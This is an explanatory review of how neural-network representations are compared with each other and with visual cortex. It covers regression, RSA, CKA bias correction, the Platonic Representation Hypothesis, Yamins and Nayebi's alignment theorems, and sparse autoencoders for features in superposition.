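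The most consistent components differed between pathways. Ventral stream components responded to scenes, faces, bodies, food, and text. Lateral stream components responded to groups of people interacting, implied motion, hand actions, scenes, and spaces within arm's reach. The dorsal stream had only two, for scenes and implied motion. People's ratings of the images supported these labels to varying degrees, with correlations from 0.80 for the ventral face component to 0.30 for the lateral scene component.

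Marvi and colleagues then compared each pathway with seven networks. The results for AlexNet are typical:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear regression, untrained AlexNet | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

With regression, the dorsal stream is the best match for a network trained to recognise objects. With SCA, the ventral stream scores more than three times as high as either of the other two pathways, whose scores are close to those of an untrained network.

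Marvi and colleagues attribute the difference to rotation invariance, but their own results show that this explanation is incomplete. RSA ignores rotation, or nearly so, yet it also scores the ventral stream highest, at about 1.6 times the next pathway. When they matched the brain's components one-to-one with the network's, which is also sensitive to axes, they found only modest similarity in all three pathways. Sensitivity to axes was therefore not needed to favour the ventral stream, and it was not enough to separate the pathways. SCA's second step, which reduces each image to its dominant component, must account for part of the sharp contrast. The dorsal score may also be low because so few dorsal components were consistent across people.

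The paper concludes more broadly that these networks share tuning axes with the ventral stream, but *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* gives a reason to doubt this. It found units in artificial networks that prefer categories such as faces, but these units lacked the stable response profiles of the corresponding human brain regions. The researchers also predicted those regions' responses from the network without any of its category-selective units, then from those units alone, and concluded that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. SCA compares which images share a dominant component, so it could find agreement even if no single unit behaves like a face region.

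### Predicting in both directions

Conclusions can also depend on the direction of a regression. Researchers usually predict the brain from the model, which doesn't reveal features that the model has but the brain lacks. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) tested whether real models have such features by also predicting the models' units from neurons in macaque IT. According to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), the study used 1,320 natural photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, plus 300 images of the same objects in other styles, including line drawings.

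Muzellec and Kar found that models that explained about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained units that those neurons could not predict. They call these units "unique" and the units that IT shares "common". Neurons from two monkeys predicted each other about equally well.

The common units are also more relevant to behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar found that a model's "best" units were better than its "worst" units at predicting how well humans and macaques could tell objects apart. Neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were also better predictors of human behaviour.

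Neurons that the electrodes missed could explain some of the asymmetry. Symmetry between monkeys does not rule this out, because two recordings of similar size and quality would predict each other about equally well even if both missed most of IT. A better control would test whether a set of neurons predicts another monkey's neurons more accurately than it predicts an equal number of model units.

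Incomplete recordings are unlikely to fully explain the gap, though, because reverse predictivity also depends on how a model was trained. It is higher for networks trained adversarially, meaning they learned to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them. Missing neurons would not obviously lower it more for ordinary networks. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features that help with their training images but do not generalise, and that brains have fewer of these.

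This seems to conflict with the finding by Chen and Bonner that brains and very different networks share a small set of features. Mineault resolves the conflict by looking at variance. Suppose a model shares ten components with the brain, each with a variance of 9, and has 1,000 components of its own, each with a variance of 0.01. CKA weights components by their squared variance, so replacing all 1,000 with noise would lower the score by about one part in 8,000. Yet most of the model's dimensions would have no counterpart in the brain, so many units could score low on reverse predictivity.

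Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of measure. Chen and Bonner got the same result with different measures, including regression without a penalty, and in every network layer and person they tested. Such a finding deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single measure.

### When models tie

A regression score can also fail to distinguish models that make different predictions about other experiments. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* begins with a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit they were meant to explain.

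Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, show that the problem can arise even within one network. They used two regressions to predict one person's average response in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, from a late layer of AlexNet. One was ordinary ridge regression, and the other allowed only positive weights and pushed most of them to zero. The two regressions predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

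The researchers then silenced the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in each regression and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell for each of 1,000 categories. The two sets of losses correlated at only 0.149. Under the sparse, positive regression, several of the categories that lost the most accuracy had faces in their images, such as "trombone", which often shows someone playing one. Under ridge regression, the categories that lost the most included container ships and poles. The regressions therefore predict different effects from damage to the face area, although their scores are almost the same. Damage to the real face area tends to impair face recognition, which favours the sparse version, but the demonstration used one region in one person.

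Experiments on real neurons can also distinguish between models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) starts from the observation that hundreds of distinct models predict visual responses equally well. The researchers used leading models to synthesise images intended to drive a chosen neuron in a monkey's visual cortex to specific firing rates. Each series of images targeted 11 rates, some within the neuron's normal range and some far beyond it. The researchers showed the images to monkeys while recording the neuron. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting responses differed in how well they could control the neuron.

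The earlier confound between faces and brightness shows why trying to control a neuron can reveal model errors that predicting its responses misses. Suppose researchers use each model to generate an image that should make a face neuron fire more. A model that relies on brightness produces a brighter image, and a model that relies on faces produces a more striking face, but only the second image will make the neuron fire more. Each image shows which feature its model relies on, so the researchers don't have to guess the confound in advance.

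Such a test still depends on how the researchers connect the model to the neuron. A model could fail because it lacks the right features or because the regression weighted the wrong ones, as in Prince and colleagues' example. Good control of one neuron at a time also does not show that the whole population has the right geometry.

### High scores for unrelated data

So far, the measures have disagreed because they respond to different properties. Some also give high scores to systems that have nothing in common. Suppose two systems consist of pure noise, with d independent units each and n stimuli. Their expected CKA is not zero but roughly d/(n + d):

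| Units per stimulus | Approximate CKA of two unrelated systems |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.98 |

This happens because random patterns in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have almost the same length. Each system's matrix of inner products then has large, nearly equal numbers on its diagonal, where each stimulus is paired with itself, and much smaller numbers everywhere else, so any two such matrices look alike. Units in real systems are correlated, so there are fewer independent dimensions and the effect is smaller than in the table, but it still grows with the number of units. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder and find that it also affects Procrustes distance.

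*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that CKA is especially prone to bias in comparisons between networks and brains, because neural datasets usually have far more units than stimuli. This bias matters more now that some researchers train networks to increase their CKA with neural recordings. The paper recommends a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal of each similarity matrix and corrects for its absence.

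Some measures don't have this problem. RSA usually correlates only the distances between different stimuli, and that correlation averages zero when one system's stimulus labels are shuffled at random. Regression scores on held-out stimuli also average about zero for unrelated data.

A second source of inflation affects all of these measures. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. If each comparison between unrelated layers had a 5 per cent chance of passing some threshold, and the comparisons were independent, at least one of 100 would pass 99.4 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is weaker, but deeper networks still allow more comparisons, and so more chances of a high score. They also tend to be wider, so both kinds of inflation favour large models.

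Gröger and colleagues correct both with the same procedure. They shuffle the stimulus labels of one system, which destroys any real relation between the two but leaves each system's internal structure intact, and recalculate the score. They repeat this 200 times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

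where s is the original score, and any negative result becomes zero. If τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. To correct for the choice of the best layer, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and find the best score again. Correcting each pair of layers separately is not enough, because picking the best of the corrected scores would bring back the inflation.

In simulations with unrelated data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the method closely matched the existing debiased version of CKA. The method assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable. If some belong together, such as frames from the same video, researchers have to restrict the shuffling to preserve those groups.

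### Do networks converge?

This correction matters most for claims that models become more alike as they grow. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the best-known such claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality, as images and text are in this hypothesis.

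Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is more local than CKA or RSA. For each stimulus, it finds the k most similar stimuli in each system and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. They set k to 10, so a photograph scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest neighbours have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its own caption. With n stimuli, two unrelated systems would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is less than 0.01 for 1,024 stimuli and does not depend on the number of units.

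Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and their captions, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. The models had between 0.19 and 8 units per stimulus, so the widest were at serious risk of inflated scores. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
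|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which stimuli are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Even among close neighbours, the distances did not match across networks. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same pattern.

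The correction weakens the original hypothesis less than it might seem to. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, quote Huh and colleagues as finding only a very weak trend with CKA in the first place. The nearest-neighbour result, which was the main evidence for the hypothesis, still holds after the correction. A correlation of 0.45 with capability is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not evidence that global convergence is absent.

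Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the explanation for the effect of width. They argue that wider networks can keep features more nearly perpendicular, so that the features interfere less. Wider networks might then really be more alike. Because trained networks are far from random noise, this is a reasonable objection to using the noise table above as a guide to real networks. It is a weaker objection to the calibration, because shuffling labels preserves whatever structure a network has.

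They suggest a reason why neighbourhoods agree when distances do not. Suppose every network represents an image as a sum of the same few attributes, such as "animal", "outdoors" and "striped", but each network weights them differently. Two images that share many attributes are neighbours in every network. The distance between images of a zebra and a tennis court, which share few attributes, depends on each network's weights.

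However, agreement about neighbours depends on the number of stimuli. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 image–text pairs to a million and kept k at 10. The trend for more capable language models to align better with vision became much weaker. With 1,024 stimuli, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and two networks can agree on them by grouping animals with animals. With a million, they are the closest 0.001 per cent, and the networks have to agree on much finer distinctions. The networks may therefore share broad categories but not the details within them.

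Despite doubts about whether the trend continues in newer language models, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it does, provided that the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can be more alike than models trained to align images with text. But they are still much less alike than two models of the same modality, so any shared representation is far from complete.

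A theoretical result suggests why the agreement is only partial. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) considers models that learn by relating pairs of observations, such as two views of the same scene. If images and text depict the same world, and the pairs in each relate the same states of that world, the two training problems differ only in their coordinates, so their solutions match up to a rotation. Language models instead learn by predicting the next word, which the paper finds to be a very inefficient route to alignment. Its own text model, with 109 million parameters, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did.

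This theorem bears on the dispute about axes because it holds only up to a rotation. Even if the Platonic hypothesis were exactly true in this form, only rotation-blind measures would be sure to show perfect agreement, and a researcher who matched individual units could find little agreement.

The hypothesis is more doubtful for brains. Huh and colleagues speculated that it extends to them, citing evidence that deep networks can predict the responses of neurons in visual cortex. Mineault points out that if this were exactly right, neuroscientists could wait for better models to converge on the brain. But models still explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons, as they did ten years ago. He cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which image classifiers with more than about 70 per cent accuracy explained less of the variance in high-level visual neurons. He also cites work by Gokce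 and Schrimpf in which more training data kept improving the match with behaviour but not with neurons.

These results come from vision models and a limited set of neural benchmarks, so they do not rule out convergence on other tasks. Yamins and Nayebi expect convergence to be nearly inevitable when the task is hard enough.

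## Whether hard tasks make the choice of measure irrelevant

Much of the dispute about measures would disappear if two systems that match on a loose measure also had to match on a strict one. Yamins and Nayebi prove this under certain conditions. If two networks without redundant units solve a hard enough task, and a linear map relates their responses, their individual units must also match. Linear regression and unit matching would then lead to the same conclusion.

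The theory grew out of an informal principle. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that the number of solutions goes down as a task gets harder, so any two systems that solve a hard task are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A network that can sort the photographs is therefore more likely to resemble the visual system of a monkey, which also recognises objects well.

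Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. They acknowledge that this makes the principle a tautology, since a harder task then cannot have more solutions than an easier one. The definition also leaves many tasks unranked, because a network that recognises speech usually can't recognise faces, and vice versa. By contrast, their claim that natural vision is hard enough to leave few solutions could be wrong. They support it by pointing out that many attempts at computer vision failed before one worked, and that evolution and engineering arrived at similar solutions. However, a brain structure may also be widespread because species inherited it from a common ancestor, even if other structures would have worked equally well. In that case, a network trained on the task need not resemble the brain.

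### From linear agreement to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi state the principle mathematically for networks in which each unit applies ReLU, or a smooth version called softplus, to the weighted sum of its inputs. They compare these sums before the function is applied. Let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the sums in corresponding layers of networks A and B for an input x.

The layers are weakly aligned if a single affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift, turns A's sums into B's for every input:

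z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

The map must also be injective, so that different patterns in A stay different in B. The layers are strongly aligned if each unit in A also has its own partner in B, whose sum is always a fixed multiple of the A unit's sum.

The theory counts only the units whose ReLUs affect the computation. A unit is a "used axis" if its sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and its output has a nonzero weight in the next layer. If the sum is always positive, the ReLU changes nothing. The used-axis budget, m(ε), is the smallest number of used axes a layer can have in any network of the same architecture that solves the task with an error of at most ε.

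Suppose the networks are weakly aligned at one layer and at the next, and no two units in a layer switch on and off at the same inputs. The theorem then guarantees that every used axis in A's earlier layer has its own partner in B, and that

aligned share ≥ m(ε) / d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. If the task forces a layer of 1,000 units to use at least 600 of them, at least 60 per cent have an exact partner.

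For example, suppose the face and house units each have a sum of 1 when their object is present and −1 when it is absent. Network A has these two units, and network B has the same sums rotated by 45 degrees.

| Image | A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| House | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
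| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, the networks are weakly aligned, because a rotation turns A's patterns into B's. After the ReLU, no affine map can do this. In A, the face and house patterns add up to (1, 1), and so do the patterns for "both" and "neither". Any affine map would keep these two sums equal to each other, but in B they are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41).

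The next layer could hide the mismatch on these four images by giving B's two units equal weights. It couldn't do this over a continuous range of images, because a ReLU's output has a kink wherever its sum crosses zero. An injective affine map can't remove or create kinks, so if the next layers agree, both networks must have kinks at the same inputs. Two affine functions that are zero at the same inputs are multiples of each other, so each used unit in A must be a multiple of a unit in B.

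The proof therefore applies only if the affine map holds over a continuous range of responses. If a fit is perfect only because there are more units than stimuli, it implies nothing about individual units.

"Strong alignment" is also weaker than it sounds, because the multiple can be negative. Suppose network A has three units with sums x, y and −x − y, network B has units with sums −x, −y and x + y, and the next layer adds the three outputs. Both networks always compute the same total. For example, when x = 2 and y = −1, A's outputs are 2, 0 and 0, and B's are 0, 1 and 1. The networks count as strongly aligned, although no unit ever responds at the same time as its partner. The stricter conditions that Yamins and Nayebi use for deeper networks rule this case out.

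Difficulty plays a smaller part in the theorem than their summary, "hard tasks cause privileged axes", suggests. The units match because the networks agree at two successive layers and use their ReLUs. Difficulty only guarantees that a minimum number of units are used. "Hard" also has an unusual meaning here. For a network with one hidden layer, computing the absolute values of 1,000 unrelated numbers counts as hard, because it takes at least 1,000 units with kinks in different places.

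### When agreement is only approximate

Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. It counts the units that match with at least a chosen accuracy θ, where 1 is a perfect match:

aligned share ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ is the size of B's weights between them. The constant κ depends on θ and on the set of networks being compared. If two networks move closer to exact weak alignment during training, all the units the task requires eventually match with accuracy θ.

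The proof shows that κ is greater than zero but doesn't give its value, and the guarantee depends heavily on it. For a layer of 1,000 units with a budget of 600 and ‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂ equal to 2, at least 58.4 per cent of the units match if κ is 0.5. If κ is 0.05, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating such constants for standard architectures to future work.

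### Working back from the last layer

Both versions assume that the networks already agree at two successive layers. The zippering theorem is meant to explain how this could come about. It starts from two networks that are weakly aligned only at the last layer. Under its conditions, their units must then match one layer earlier. Matching units are also weakly aligned, so the same argument applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input. (Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with helping them find key steps of the proof.)

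The main condition is that every layer is minimal. Roughly, each unit must affect the next layer in a way that no other unit in its layer does. This excludes duplicate units, units with no effect, and groups like the three units above, whose sums always cancel.

The theorem must also cover networks that compute the same function by different internal steps. For example, one network might have extra layers that together leave their input unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks this is either impossible or requires weights that a random choice would have zero probability of producing.

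The approximate version of this theorem includes a factor L for each layer, which limits how much an error can grow on the way back. If e is the error at the last layer,

aligned share ≥ 1 − e² × (product of all L²) / ((1 − θ)²d)

Suppose each layer has 1,000 units, e is 0.1, θ is 0.9, and the error can double at every step:

| Layers back from the last | Guaranteed share of matching units |
|---|---|
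| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 74.4% |
| 5 | None |

A small disagreement at the output can therefore leave the early layers of a deep network unconstrained. Good performance doesn't even guarantee that the disagreement at the output is small. Two image classifiers can choose the same label while assigning very different scores to the other labels, so their outputs may not be related by an affine map.

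The theorem is named after what Thobani and colleagues call zippering, in which linear agreement between copies of a network falls after each activation function and recovers in the next layer's sums. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the falls as evidence that the activation functions are necessary. They argue that if the copies still agreed linearly after a ReLU, the ReLU would have to be irrelevant to the task.

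This does not follow, because two identical networks can depend on their ReLUs and still agree perfectly after them. The same is true of any two networks whose units match up to positive rescaling, because a ReLU preserves that match. The falls are better evidence that many units in the copies do not match. This fits Thobani and colleagues' other finding, that soft matching related the copies less well than linear regression did.

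Yamins and Nayebi's explanation of the recovery is more convincing. Invertible weights could not restore linear agreement, so the next layer must suppress some of the directions in which the copies differ. This explains why the sums agree, but it doesn't explain why individual units would.

### A core geometry

The theory does not apply directly to RSA and CKA, because their scores depend on how many units carry each feature. Suppose one system has M copies of a face unit and one house unit, and another has one face unit and M copies of the house unit. If the next layer divides each feature's weight among its copies, both systems compute the same function. They contain the same two kinds of unit, and each system's responses can be predicted perfectly from the other's. Yet their linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.6 for three copies and about 0.2 for ten.

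Yamins and Nayebi therefore divide a network's geometry into two parts, using Theiss and colleagues' account of redundant neurons. If X is the response matrix, the table of inner products between stimuli is

XXᵀ = Σⱼ γⱼ fⱼfⱼᵀ + Σₖ ηₖ uₖuₖᵀ

Each fⱼ is the column of responses for a feature the function needs, and each uₖ is the column for a feature that only redundant units contribute. The weights γⱼ and ηₖ depend on how many copies of each feature there are and how strongly they respond. Under further assumptions, almost every minimal network that computes the function has the same set of needed features, which Yamins and Nayebi call the essential core. Networks with the same core can still have different geometries, because the function does not determine the weights γⱼ.

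To obtain one, they "canonicalise" the core by choosing the weights by a rule. One rule scales every needed feature to the same length and weights them equally. The other gives more weight to features that the next layer reads strongly, relative to the difficulty of producing them. Under either rule, minimal ReLU networks that are exactly weakly aligned at two successive layers get a perfect RSA or CKA score, provided the second rule measures difficulty in shared coordinates. The systems with extra face and house units would also score 1 under the equal-weight rule.

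A researcher who cares about geometry may not accept this as a defence of RSA. The equal-weight rule ignores the tripling of the house unit, a change that a geometric comparison is meant to detect. It also rescales each unit separately, so its score can change when the axes rotate. In both respects it behaves more like unit matching than like RSA. The rule is also hard to apply to a brain, because researchers would have to decide which noisy neurons are copies of one another. The other rule requires the strength of each neuron's outgoing connections, which recordings of responses don't provide.

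Uneven recording distorts geometry similarly, even without redundancy. Suppose a brain area has four patches that contribute equally strong but unrelated geometries. Recordings from only one patch would have an RSA score of 1/√4, or 0.5, against the whole area, and recording more neurons there would not raise it. A complete model could still predict every recorded neuron perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that redundancy or uneven sampling could explain why scores from ridge regression, RSA and CKA correlated at only 0.64 to 0.73 across the models that Ansh Soni and colleagues tested. Canonicalising can correct for extra copies but not for features missing from the recordings.

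The theory also predicts that, among networks that perform a hard task well, linear regression should track behavioural similarity better than ordinary RSA or CKA does. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but their set included untrained networks, to which the theory does not apply. Repeating their analysis with only accurate networks would be a fair test.

### Do the conditions hold?

Nobody knows how close trained networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They also point out that language models keep improving when developers increase size, data and computing power together, which suggests that the added units are useful.

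This is weak evidence about the budget of any one layer, which is the fewest axes it would need to use if every other layer could adapt. In a network with 50 layers, the others might do most of one layer's work, so its budget could be small however hard the task is. Pruning units from a layer and retraining the network would give a better estimate.

Earlier results suggest that networks have considerable redundancy or freedom in their internal responses. Li and colleagues proposed that copies of a network may use different numbers of units for the same feature. Chen and Bonner found that most components of vision networks were specific to one network. Huang and colleagues greatly changed the internal responses of image classifiers while leaving their outputs almost the same. The theory could still hold if these networks are not minimal or if the differences do not matter for the task. But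 if most of a layer is redundant, the theorem guarantees matches for only a small share of its units. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* anticipated part of this problem, noting that the approach should work best when a network is only just large enough for its task.

Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal solutions in brains because they save energy. But redundancy helps to reduce noise. Averaging ten neurons with the same tuning and independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of about three. If a layer had ten copies of every unit, its budget could be no more than a tenth of its width, and the theorem would guarantee matches for at most 10 per cent of its units.

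It is also uncertain whether training avoids the exceptional weights. These have zero probability if weights are spread evenly over all possible values, but training does not choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect training to favour them. Yet in some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, gradient descent lined up the hidden neurons along a few directions. This alignment, which random weights would almost never produce, makes the layer far from minimal.

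Comparisons with brains are further complicated because models still leave about half of the variance in IT neurons unexplained. Suppose two successive layers have 1,000 units each, every unit has a variance of 1, ‖W‖ is 1, and the affine maps miss half of the variance in both layers. The approximate theorem then subtracts 2/κ² from the guaranteed share, so it guarantees nothing unless κ is greater than 1.4.

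Weak alignment also requires more than the usual regression from model to brain. The map must be injective, so one should be able to recover the model's responses from the brain's, but Muzellec and Kar found many model units whose responses they could not predict from IT neurons. The theorem also applies to the sums before the activation function, whereas electrodes usually record a neuron's output.

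### The residual stream of transformers

The theory implies that the MLP units a transformer uses should match across weakly aligned networks, as should its attention heads, which combine information from different words or parts of an image. It does not imply this for residual stream units, because the surrounding weights can compensate for a change of axes there. Yamins and Nayebi argue that earlier studies failed to find privileged axes in vision transformers because they looked in the residual stream.

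De Varda and colleagues found privileged axes in the residual stream of language models, although the effect was small. They note that the theory does not predict this finding. But it doesn't contradict the theorems, which show only that the residual stream's axes need not match. The theorems concern what a network computes, so they don't cover any preference for certain axes that comes from an optimiser such as Adam.

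The result does show that the theory doesn't fully explain privileged axes. A more direct test would be to apply the same rotations to the MLP units of the same language models. If the theory describes trained transformers well, the native axes should have a much larger advantage there than in the residual stream.

### Should researchers stop looking for the right measure?

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the field should move away from looking for the right measure, because their results make the question "a bit moot". This would be reasonable for nearly perfect models, since several measures would reach their maximum together. But most comparisons involve imperfect models, and the theorems, which guarantee something only about perfect agreement, can't be used to rank them. Regression and RSA can disagree about which model is better when, for example, one expresses the right features in the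 wrong proportions and another has the right proportions but lacks some of the features.

The theory can still help researchers interpret disagreements between measures. If two networks agree linearly at successive layers but their units match poorly, researchers can silence the unmatched units and see whether task performance drops. If it doesn't, those units may be redundant. If it does, the linear agreement was probably not close enough for the theorem to apply. This check requires both measures, which is a reason to keep using more than one.

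Cao and Yamins also recommend training and comparing models on difficult, natural tasks from the start. Neuroscientists often begin with a simplified task and plan to study the realistic version later. Cao and Yamins argue that this can backfire because a simple task has many solutions, most of them unlike the brain's. They cite work in which a network trained on images with little variation generalised poorly and developed features unlike those in the brain.

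This is good advice for choosing what to train a network on, but natural images make confounds, like the one between faces and brightness, harder to remove. Cao and Yamins accept that experiments still need careful controls and that a harder task can make those controls more difficult to design. Researchers can train the network on natural images and then use specially chosen images to compare it with a brain.

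## Whether neurons or learned features should be matched

Two networks may respond to the same things and still have poorly matching units, because each unit responds to several things and the networks combine them differently. Yamins and Nayebi's theory of hard tasks does not rule this out, because it assumes that a linear map relates the two networks, and there may be no such map between networks that mix features differently. Some researchers therefore extract features from each network and match those. Others argue that the units of modern networks are clean enough to study directly.

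### Three features in two units

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. For example, one unit in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Neuroscientists call the same property mixed selectivity.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature, such as the presence of a face, has its own direction in the space of responses, and the directions overlap because there are too many to all be perpendicular. This works as long as few features are present at once.

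Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. In the face-and-house system rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to faces and houses, but the system has only two features and their directions are still perpendicular.

Adding cars to the example produces superposition. Suppose two networks each represent faces, houses and cars with two units, and no image contains more than one of these objects. In network A, the car direction lies halfway between the face and house directions, while in network B, the house direction lies halfway between the face and car directions.

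| Image | Network A | Network B | Features in both (face, house, car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| House | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Car | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Empty scene | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Both networks distinguish all four images, but every kind of measure understates their agreement. The average matched correlation between their units is 0.62. The correlation between their RDMs is −0.50, because the face is furthest from the house in A and furthest from the car in B. Even ordinary regression explains only 49 per cent of the variance in B. In A, the car's pattern is 0.71 times the sum of the face and house patterns. Any linear map preserves that relation, which does not hold in B, so a map that fits the other three images gets the car wrong.

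If the features add up, an image with both a face and a house is ambiguous in A, because its pattern, (1, 1), is also the pattern for a car feature of strength 1.41. In B, the same image has the pattern (1.71, 0.71), which no single object produces. Another system could therefore recover different information from the two networks, and a comparison should detect this.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the effect for larger networks. They write a network's responses as y = Dz, where z lists the strengths of the features and each column of D is one feature's direction. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear CKA and a version of RSA based on inner products both approach

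Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²)), with G = DᵀD

for two networks with the same features. G is the table of inner products between feature directions, so the score depends on how each network arranges its features. If both networks arrange n features in m units at random and independently, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n).

Two networks that each represent the same 1,000 features in 100 units would have a similarity score of only 0.09. Two networks with 300 units and 1,000 features each would score about 0.12 even if they shared only half of their features. The pair with less in common gets the higher score because its features are less compressed. Liu and colleagues found reversals like this in simulations.

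The networks may still encode the features despite the low score. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of units needed grows roughly as k ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number present at once. With 10 of 1,000 features present, this expression is about 46, so 100 units could be enough, depending on the constant that multiplies it.

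The calculation assumes that the two networks arrange their features independently, which makes the effect as large as possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neurons tuned to edges and faces recur across individuals and species, which suggests that some features have dedicated neurons in the brain. In rotation tests, native axes also agreed across language models slightly better than chance, so those models' arrangements may not be fully independent.

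### Matching features in place of units

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's responses. It approximates each response pattern y with a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A common version calculates

f = TopK(ReLU(E(y − b))), ŷ = Df + b

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to bring ŷ as close as possible to y. Each entry of f is the strength of one learned feature, and the dictionary usually has more features than the original network has units.

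In network A, the autoencoder could take the inner product of each pattern with the three feature directions and keep only the largest. The car's pattern gives 0.71 for face, 0.71 for house and 1 for car, so only the car feature remains. An autoencoder with the right directions for each network would produce the last column of the table for both networks, and matching these features would give a perfect score.

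*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) gives a three-step argument for this approach. Identifiability theory, which studies when training determines what a network learns, implies that classifiers learn linear mixtures of the underlying features. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which sparse coding can separate these mixtures. Behavioural tasks then test whether the separated features correspond to concepts that people recognise. Comparing two networks requires only the first two steps, since networks could share a feature that means nothing to people.

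André Longon, David Klindt and Meenakshi Khosla tested the remedy in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They first trained small networks of 8, 16 or 32 units to represent 64 known features, each present 10 per cent of the time. In two copies of a network trained from different random starts, the units combined the same features in different ways. When they compared which features each unit combined, almost every unit's best match in the other copy scored below 0.5.

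Replacing the units with autoencoder features sharply raised the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units. It lowered the score for the networks with 8 units, perhaps because those two copies shared few features.

The results for full-sized image classifiers were also mixed. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Features matched better than units in both of the transformer layers they tested and in a late layer of ResNet50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. The researchers suggest that the middle layer contains simpler features that need little separation, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of separating them.

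With linear regression, features generally helped only when they replaced the units of the predicting network. This makes sense because regression can combine separate features to fit each polysemantic unit it predicts. This result also makes the method practical for brains, since researchers seldom have enough voxel data to train an autoencoder on them. Features improved predictions of fMRI responses in the ventral visual cortex by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer.

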